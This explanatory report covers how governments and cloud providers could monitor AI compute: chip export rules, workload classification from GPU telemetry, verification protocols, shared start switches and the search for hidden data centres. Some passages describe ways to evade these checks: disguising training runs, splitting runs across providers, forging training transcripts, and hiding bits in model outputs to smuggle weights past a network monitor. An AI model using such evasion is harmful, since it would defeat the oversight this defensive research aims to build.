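The rule indirectly forces foreign data centres to check their customers, because those that refuse risk losing their supply of chips. A chip seller has to ask what a data centre knows about its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the department presumes that the seller knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

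Whether the department had the power to issue the rule is less clear. It used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that the bill would leave regulators to decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict. Congress may instead settle the matter through the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that this bill is now set to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against Chinese AI companies using advanced chips remotely.

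The department also maintains that a rule from October 2023 had already banned these rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that would surprise many of the companies involved, since data centre operators in Southeast Asia had grown quickly by renting chips to Chinese firms in the belief that it was legal.

The limit is strict for the race at the frontier. 750 H100s running at 30 percent of top speed for 100 days perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. But they would pass 10^23 FLOP in five days. The rule also depends on where the customer is based, so a dangerous group with a company registered in Brazil or France, for example, could rent as many chips as it could pay for.

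Nvidia's own policy is looser than the law. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, the company has told customers that it will not sell to those who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A provider with 10,000 chips could rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies, nearly seven times the legal limit, and still comply with that policy.

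### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Even after verifying a customer, a provider must rely on the customer's own account of what it is using the chips for. The provider could check that account by reading the customer's code, but AI developers guard their code and data closely, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make this technically impossible.

A cloud provider knows from the order how many chips the customer wants, for how long, and with what connections between them. A large training run needs very fast connections. Power use also helps distinguish training from inference, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token and so uses more energy for the same text. The volume of network traffic is another sign, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. Performance counters inside each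 chip provide the most detail, since they record what kinds of operations it carries out, but reading them can slow the work. One method that uses these counters to identify types of inference makes the work 13 to 54 times slower, according to figures in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

Workload classification means inferring from such signals whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. A classifier has to look at how the signals change over time, because other workloads can look like training in a single snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that involved no training, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was typical of training.

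### How well classification works

Rahman and Tajdari's main experiment, published in June 2026, used only signals that cost nothing to collect. Nvidia's chips can report nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use, clock speeds and the flow of data in and out. None of these reveals the customer's model or data.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours in all, on nine Nvidia chip models from four generations, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised 421 of those as something else. There were 352 inference runs, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

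The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote. The version meant for practical use first separates machine learning from other work, then separates training from other machine learning. A random forest tested on half-minute stretches of runs that were not in its training data was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a chip was training. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well. When the researchers left one chip model out of the training data, accuracy on that model was still above 99 percent.

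They then tried to evade the classifier, devising 20 families of disguises over five rounds and retraining it after each round. New disguises often worked at first, some almost completely. After retraining, the classifier caught every kind of disguise it had been shown. It also caught an average of about 95 percent of disguises left out of its training data, which is a more telling result because a real evader would try something new. It did worse against attackers who had studied its inner workings, and caught fewer than half of the runs in the hardest family. It caught nearly all the disguised runs that used several chips at once, which matter most because nobody trains a large model on one chip.

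No run in the experiment used more than eight chips in one machine, while a frontier run uses thousands of machines. The researchers also did not include inference for many simultaneous users, which is much of what cloud chips do, and they assumed that nobody falsifies the readings. That assumption is reasonable when a customer rents machines that the provider controls. If the provider itself is under suspicion, an outside monitor would need proofs generated by the hardware.

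Some weaknesses would be easy to repair. In one test, the researchers plugged a desktop computer into a meter and found that certain disguises raised the computer's power draw without showing up in the chip's own readings. A provider that also metered whole racks would catch more of these disguises.

Disguising a training run also wastes compute, because the chips spend time on decoy work. If disguise took ten times as many chips, a customer who wanted 10^26 FLOP of training in 100 days would need about 390,000 H100s instead of 39,000, and hardly anyone could rent that many unnoticed. For 10^23 FLOP, the customer would need only 390 instead of 39. The need to hide is therefore a much greater obstacle to reaching the frontier than to training a small model with a dangerous speciality.

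### False alarms

An accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 1 in 1,000 is a prohibited training run, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of prohibited runs and 99 percent of permitted jobs. It catches 99 of the 100 prohibited runs but also flags 999 of the 99,900 permitted jobs. The provider gets about ten false alarms for each true one. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would get about 31.

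Even this overstates how well the classifier would find prohibited runs, because it detects training, and most training is legal. Whether a run is prohibited depends on who the customer is, how large the run is and what the model is for, which the readings cannot show.

A provider can reduce the problem by testing fewer jobs, such as only the very large ones. If 1 in 20 of those were prohibited, the same 99 percent test would give about five true alarms for each false one. Running a second 99 percent test on the 1,098 jobs flagged in the first example would also help, leaving 98 true alarms and 10 false ones, provided the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both relied on power draw might well wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent job.

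Very large jobs are so rare that a provider could call each customer. Jobs of a few hundred chips are far more common, so a provider would have to either investigate many innocent customers or set the classifier to flag fewer jobs and miss more prohibited runs.

### Splitting a run between providers

A customer can also stay below the trigger by splitting one large activity into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. If a developer had divided the training of Llama 3.1-405B equally among four cloud companies, each would have seen about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The developer's legal duties would have stayed the same, because they depend on the whole model, but no single provider would have had reason to ask about them.

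Splitting a training run between providers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data so often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe newer methods in which copies of a model train separately and synchronise rarely, often cutting communication by a factor of 500. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only every 38 minutes. Providers might still notice regular transfers between their clusters and a competitor's, but Kryś and colleagues doubt that they could do so reliably without sharing information.

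To recognise such a run, someone would have to see that different accounts have the same owner, that their jobs overlap or follow one another, and that together they exceed the threshold. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring* (2025) that this is possible as long as each provider can classify the work on its own chips. If two of the four providers mistook their share of the Llama run for inference, the remaining total would be only half the true figure. Rahman and Tajdari in effect tested whether providers can classify work reliably enough when they ran the classifier on disguised workloads.

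Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When American law required them to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers began to spread their money over several days and accounts. Congress eventually made the splitting itself a crime, so investigators can now pursue a series of deposits that would each be legal alone. A similar offence for splitting compute would let authorities act on the pattern of use without first proving that the model was dangerous.

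Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect a cloud scheme to be much cheaper because so few customers would reach the reporting threshold. But the savings shrink if the scheme must also catch structuring, where a customer splits a run among providers to stay below the threshold. To detect a run of 10^25 FLOP split evenly among 20 providers, each provider would have to report any customer using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is only about 190 chips running for 100 days. Many ordinary businesses would then be reported, causing more false alarms.

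Providers could instead share information about their customers directly with each other, but American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on this. A common body that received the reports in confidence would avoid the problem, though it would hold detailed information about who is developing AI and would need strong protection against leaks.

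### Small, foreign and peer-to-peer providers

Egan and Heim would apply their scheme only to providers with enough chips for a customer to exceed the trigger. A company with 1,000 H100s can supply about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would be exempt. The exemption does little harm at the frontier, since a customer would need 1,700 such companies to match the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if a dangerous model took only 10^23 FLOP, a customer could train it on one such company's chips in four days. Small providers also have less money for compliance staff and may be more reluctant to lose a customer.

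Developers who own their chips have no cloud provider to check them. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies should keep equivalent records of their internal use. A smaller actor could also avoid customer checks by buying a few hundred chips, though this might cost more than renting.

With foreign providers, the monitor itself may be breaking the rules. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, the cloud company with the missing Nvidia chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies by adding them to its Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new American rule gives foreign providers a reason to cooperate if they want more American chips. It gives less reason to a provider that already has all the chips it needs, and none to one that uses only Chinese hardware.

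The rule does cover some middlemen, since a licence is also required when someone uses rented chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Host governments could collect more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. In banking, an international body publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and its members examine customers from those countries more closely. Chipmakers and large cloud companies could likewise examine providers in lax countries more closely if their governments agreed on a list.

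Peer-to-peer networks are even harder to monitor. The online marketplaces that Kembery studied have an operator whom the authorities can order to check customers. In a fully peer-to-peer system, computers join without anyone's approval, coordinate directly and use cryptography to verify each other's work. No one keeps a list of customers or has the power to suspend them. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully peer-to-peer, although some developers were aiming for it. How much compute such networks could gather depends on how far they can pool sites. If one became large enough to matter, the authorities would face the problem Kembery described, in which many separate owners each see only a small part of the training run.

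## Proving how chips were used without a trusted central inspector

Someone who distrusts a cloud company, or the government it answers to, has little reason to trust the company's records. Inspectors from a rival state could check the records against the code and data, but that access could also let them steal the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a developer to prove what its chips did while revealing almost nothing else.

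*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four parts. An inspector has to confirm that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other work, and that there are no undeclared chips. Snapshots, recomputation, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware help with the first three, but they do not find chips that the inspector does not already know about.

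Most of these methods use a hash, a short code calculated from data. Anyone with the data can quickly recalculate the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today without showing the data behind it, but cannot swap in different data later.

### Snapshots of a model in memory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights (parameters) in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the chip, copy those weights to the owner's storage, and save a hash of them where only the firmware can write. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just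 before each snapshot.

The developer would also keep a transcript of every run, with the settings, the training data in order and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. In the data centre or at a neutral site, they would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.

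For every hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the training run that produced the weights. The two sides check it on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that has no outside connection and that both accept as secure. The cluster repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints. The inspectors learn whether the transcript fits the snapshot and whether the run broke a rule, but they never see the model.

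A hidden run would leave snapshots on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. If a share f of the chips took part and the inspectors pick n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips took part in a run, each random pick misses the run with probability 1 − f, so all n picks miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. If 1 percent of the chips took part and the inspectors check 300, they have a 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, chance of missing the run and about a 95 percent chance of finding it.

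Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that took part but happened not to save a snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. In the example, accounting for these chips lowers the chance of detection only from 95.1 to 94.3 percent.

The total number of chips does not appear in the simple formula, but it determines how large a run must be for inspectors to find it. One percent of 30,000 chips is 300, which could perform about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, as before. One percent of 3 million chips could perform a hundred times as much. To find a 300-chip run among 3 million chips with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 chips.

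Shavit calculated how many H100s inspectors would need to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Size of the hidden run | Checks per year among 100,000 chips | Checks per year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP (about the European threshold) | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP (just above the Californian threshold) | 60 | 6,020 |

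Shavit expected that an agency about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectorate, with its 280 inspectors, could monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. For runs of 10^23 FLOP, the revoked American executive order's threshold for biological models, the same formula gives about 7.6 million checks a year among 10 million chips. Dangerous runs become harder to find as better algorithms and faster chips reduce the number of chips they need, while frontier runs keep growing and remain easy to find.

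These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The list includes every chip the developer owns, and each chip is equally likely to be picked. If several companies each contribute a few chips to one run, inspectors have to sample all their chips as a single group.
- Owners cannot disable the firmware without leaving damage that inspectors would notice.
- The firmware can find the weights in memory and recognise when a chip is training a model. Until it can, some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, would have to be exempt.
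- A developer cannot invent a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

The last assumption is the least secure. Shavit adapted an older method called proof-of-learning, which researchers have since defeated with fake transcripts. A dishonest developer would have an extra advantage because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use a lot of compute to produce a false one.

One defence is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know which weights the snapshots will capture. But in some forms of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, much of the data does not exist until training is under way.

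Shavit's protocol is still a design, but some of its parts already exist. Nvidia, for example, has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and their owners may be unable to add them.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A trusted cluster can also check a declared run without any snapshots from the chips. In the procedure set out in *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to a record of the run, divided into short segments. Only then do random numbers determine which segments the checker will repeat, so the developer cannot prepare just those. The checker loads the weights w from the start of a segment, repeats the training steps with the same data and obtains new weights ŵ. It compares these with the weights w′ that the developer recorded:

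error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w‖

The error for each segment is the distance between the two results divided by how far the segment moved the model. The checker accepts the run if the largest error in the sample is below a set tolerance.

Checking a computation by repeating it usually requires some tolerance, because an honest repetition may not give identical numbers. Chips round the result of almost every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently, and that the differences can build up over a run.

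Developers can remove these differences by fixing the order of every calculation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. This makes training somewhat slower, since chips can no longer add numbers in whatever order is fastest. The researchers, who work for the company Gensyn, also published all the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A developer with secrets to protect would have to let the checker work inside secure hardware, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes for fine-tuning.

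Baker and colleagues describe several ways to cheat. A developer could join records from different runs, leaving errors only at the few joins, which a random sample would probably miss. It could also submit "training" code that copies in weights calculated earlier. Checkers can respond by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, or by testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly just saw. These tests have had only limited trials, and new forms of cheating might get past them.

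Sampling is also likely to miss small changes. If a run has 10,000 segments and the developer falsified one, a checker who repeats 300 has a 3 percent chance of finding it. This matters much more for a rule against training on dangerous biological data than for a rule on total compute, where it hardly matters, because a small amount of such data might fit into a few segments.

Even a perfect repetition shows only that the declared work took place, and the same chips may also have done something else. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time, using measurements such as power draw. This is hard because efficiency varies widely. A developer with 10,000 H100s for 100 days might declare a run at 40 percent of the chips' top speed. If the run secretly reached 50 percent, it would finish in 80 days, leaving 20 days for a hidden run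 of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under the European threshold but 86 times the old American threshold for biological models.

### Recording network traffic

Devices on a data centre's network links could give inspectors evidence that does not come from the developer. They would reveal the most about what the chips were doing if placed between individual chips. But Baker and colleagues estimate that each device would then have to handle about a terabyte of data per second, and the hardware there is proprietary and hard to modify. Devices between servers would have to handle about a tenth as much data, but could still store only samples of it. Working out from those samples which program the chips ran is an unsolved problem.

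*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes a device at the boundary between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. The inspector could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where chips would repeat the declared work to test whether it explains the traffic. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96 percent chance of revealing at least one.

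The inspector and the operator do not need to trust the same processor. Simple optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so the operator receives a copy of everything sent to the inspector and can confirm that it contains only hashes. To stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical labels on each data packet or in the packets' timing, the device overwrites the labels with random numbers that both sides help to generate and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

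An operator could still hide information in a model's answers by slightly changing its word choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 hidden bits even after inspectors repeat the work to check it. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this capacity to hide information.

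The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out, but it would not stop the run itself, and a hidden radio link or a cable that bypassed the device would defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues have tested the idea only in software, at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other companies have built devices that clean or record traffic at close to that higher speed, so the researchers expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

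### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could use one to show that a secret set of weights came from a declared training procedure. The inspector would not need a trusted cluster or a secure chip, because a false claim is practically impossible to prove.

The obstacle is that training involves an enormous number of calculations, and the proof has to cover each one, which takes far more computation than doing the calculation itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, attributes to Baker and colleagues an estimate that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

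*VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a way to prove training steps in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. Proving one step on a single training example took about 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. Fine-tuning the larger model on 10,000 examples would need about 29 days of proving on one machine, and such a run takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

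*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The developer first commits to the finished weights, and the auditor then chooses test questions. The proof shows how well those weights perform on the questions without revealing the weights or training data, though the model's general design is public. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking them took less than half a second.

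A proof of this kind could show that a model scores below some limit on a test of dangerous knowledge, but not how the developer trained the model or how much compute the training took. The developer could also submit a weak model and hide a stronger one, since the proof applies only to the weights the developer committed to.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs could eventually cover a whole frontier training run if inspectors checked only random parts of it. The developer would commit to its procedure beforehand and to intermediate results during training, while network devices recorded the traffic between servers. If inspectors challenged a step, the developer would repeat it on its own chips and prove that a random sample of the calculations was correct. If 1 percent of the numbers were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss the error only about once in 10^20 attempts.

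They estimate that the necessary changes would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's, mostly because the chips would have to calculate in a fixed order. This is only a design, and they expect a working version to take about three years from June 2026. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how each parameter should change, at a useful scale. *VeriLoRA* did this for fine-tuning, but with simplified arithmetic instead of the arithmetic that chips actually perform.

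The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Much frontier development relies on at least one of these. A smaller actor's simpler training run might therefore be easier to prove, but only if that actor agreed to take part.

### Secure chips and attestation

Chips could also report how they were used. In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity, location or software. The signed replies that help to locate a chip are one example. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved firmware, which can then record what the chip does. Baker and colleagues describe how such a chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. The chip would keep a count of all the certificates it had issued, to stop its owner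 from deleting an inconvenient one.

Nvidia and other chip designers already sell part of this technology, confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other their data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the American developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. A limited open-source system can already certify how a model was trained, but certificates that cover all of a chip's work are still only a proposal.

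The main weakness of hardware attestation is that the chip's owner can attack the chip at leisure. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A rival state might also suspect the manufacturer of building in a back door. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, calls hardware attestation important but incomplete.

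*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. This processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, prove to outsiders that the chip had followed agreed rules, and enforce limits such as a cap on total training compute. Changing the rules would not require replacing the hardware.

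A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers both new chips and additions to existing ones. The supervisor could be simpler than the AI chip and easier for rivals to inspect, but the whole system depends on the secure box that encloses both. FlexHEGs were still only a concept in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and installing verification chips of any kind would take six to ten years.

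### Sharing the start switch

If one government held the key to chips that can enforce rules, it could switch off a rival's data centres, so few other states would accept the hardware. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues discussed splitting the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, so that the chips would start a run only after enough parties had signed a digital permission. The cryptography for this is well established, but there is not yet a well-established way to lock AI chips so that they enforce it.

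Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version in 2025. Large-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed a new permission every week. The signatures would apply to all such hardware at once, so the bodies could not shut down only one country's chips. In an emergency, they could stop signing and slow AI development everywhere.

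The number of signatures required determines which failures are most dangerous. Suppose there are three signatories, and an outsider has a 10 percent chance of gaining control of each, independently of the others:

| Signatures required | Chance that the outsider can block permission | Chance that the outsider can grant permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
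| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Buterin's proposal requires all three signatures, which makes it hard to keep the chips running improperly but also lets any one body halt the world's large-scale AI hardware within a week by refusing to sign. It might refuse out of real concern, under pressure from its host government or because of a legal dispute. A halt would hurt hospitals and businesses that depended on AI as well as developers. The threat alone would give that body enormous influence, and the others might be tempted to keep a secret way to bypass the requirement.

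Requiring two of three signatures would let the system keep working despite one refusal or one captured body. But it would also let two bodies overrule the third, and a state might not accept that if the third were the only one it trusted. The percentages assume that the signatories fail independently, but two bodies that relied on the same government for funding could fail together.

Collusion would work differently under the two proposals. With a separate permission for each run, the signatories could approve their friends' projects and refuse everyone else's. They would also need to know what each run was for, which brings back the problem of protecting secrets. Buterin's all-or-nothing signature prevents favouritism, but signatories who profited from AI could agree to keep signing despite clear warnings. The signature also cannot stop one dangerous run while letting harmless work continue.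 Under either proposal, a chipmaker could collude with a customer and supply chips whose locks do not work.

Baker and colleagues mention a milder option in which the developer issues its own permissions and the inspector can see each one but not refuse it. This would reveal which chips were in use without letting outsiders switch them off, but the inspector would have no direct way to stop a dangerous run.

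### Chips outside the system

All of these methods work only on chips that the inspector knows about or that had a lock installed at the factory. A developer with secret chips could pass every check on its declared ones. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a careful cheat will choose the route with the least risk of discovery. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a forbidden run on declared chips but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret site, the cheat would build one.

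A lock that stopped a chip from working without regular permission would make the chip useless at a secret site, even if nobody found the site. But the AI chips already sold have no such lock, and a factory outside the agreement could make more without one. Locks could eventually constrain the leading developers because they need so many new chips, but a smaller actor seeking a particular dangerous capability may need only a few hundred old ones.

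## Finding undeclared computing sites

A chip registry and proofs of use cover only declared chips. To find undeclared ones, monitors have to look for what any computing site needs, such as a building, electricity, money and staff. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people instead of equipment.

### Six layers of verification

Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check every part of an agreement by itself, including whether there are hidden sites:

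1. Security features inside the chips record what each chip does.
2. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors outside the chips measure signals such as power draw, which checkers compare with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviews may lead staff to reveal violations by accident, for example through inconsistent answers.
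6. National intelligence agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking.

The layers should fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's firmware would not affect a separate power meter, and an engineer could report a violation even if both devices failed. Interviews can work even if nobody volunteers information, and intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission. The last three layers also protect the first three, because tampering with equipment requires people, who might report it.

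The technical layers would deal with hidden sites mainly by tracking chips before they go missing or by locking them, but much of that technology is unfinished. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and inspections as supplements, because a careful operator could evade each one. But avoiding one method may expose the operator to another. For example, an underwater data centre would be hard to spot by satellite, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might report it.

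### Satellite images, permits and power records

Epoch AI runs a public database of many of the world's largest AI data centres. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now covers 96 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates their share at 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. This part of distributed monitoring is already in operation, and it needs no permission from governments or owners.

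The researchers usually start from news reports, company announcements or social media posts, then study satellite images of the area. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their power.

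The cooling equipment provides an estimate of how much power the computers can use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using their model, they estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, while a permit implied about 212. About 80 percent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To estimate the number of chips, the researchers divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

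Images can also contradict what companies say. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks before the announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

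However, neither company had hidden its site. The 46 percent figure is also a poor guide to how many secret sites monitors would find. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so much of the missing compute is probably in places it hasn't examined. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even a very large data centre without a lead, because the buildings can look too ordinary. A vague lead may be enough, though. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers quickly recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

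Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from other buildings, though there is no exact cutoff. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings. Visibility also depends on design. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

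A site too small for satellites to identify can still have substantial computing power. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 946 megawatts. With the same power use per chip, a 50-megawatt site could run about 59,000. In 100 days at 30 percent of top speed, they would perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's training threshold. Their owner would still be far from the frontier, with less than 4 percent of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Running 300 H100s, enough to train a biological model above the former US threshold for such models, would take less than half a megawatt.

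Power records might reveal sites that look ordinary from above. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that monitors could measure activity on the grid or obtain grid data through espionage, then estimate a site's computing from its energy use. The estimates would be rough, and an operator could put the data centre inside a power plant to disguise its consumption. Thermal images could also help, because chips give off a lot of heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But an operator might cool an underground site by pumping the heat into a lake or the sea.

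### Rewards and protection for insiders

Hundreds of people usually work on a leading model. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287, not counting staff at Microsoft. Builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers and accountants might also know something about a hidden site. People are more likely to report what they know if they can expect a reward and protection from retaliation.

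The usual American model is the whistleblower programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces financial law. The programme pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in cases worth more than $1 million, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026). Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. *Issue Brief*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

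The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for violations of American export controls. Informants whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The Commerce Department would have to set up a secure reporting platform, open a formal investigation into credible reports within 60 days, and update informants every 30 days. Fines would pay for the whole programme.

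The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) reported that it was pending in the House of Representatives in June. It was not among the three chip bills that The Korea Times listed in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in November, so it may have to pass separately.

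Rewards based on fines work best against a company that can pay them. A smuggler's front company may have no money left to collect, and a foreign state is unlikely to pay. The bill also covers only export violations, so it would offer nothing to someone who reported a secret site using legally bought chips. Fixed payments could help when a fine can't be collected. In October 2026 the Justice Department introduced rewards of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges, whether or not a large fine follows, but only for certain kinds of healthcare and benefits fraud.

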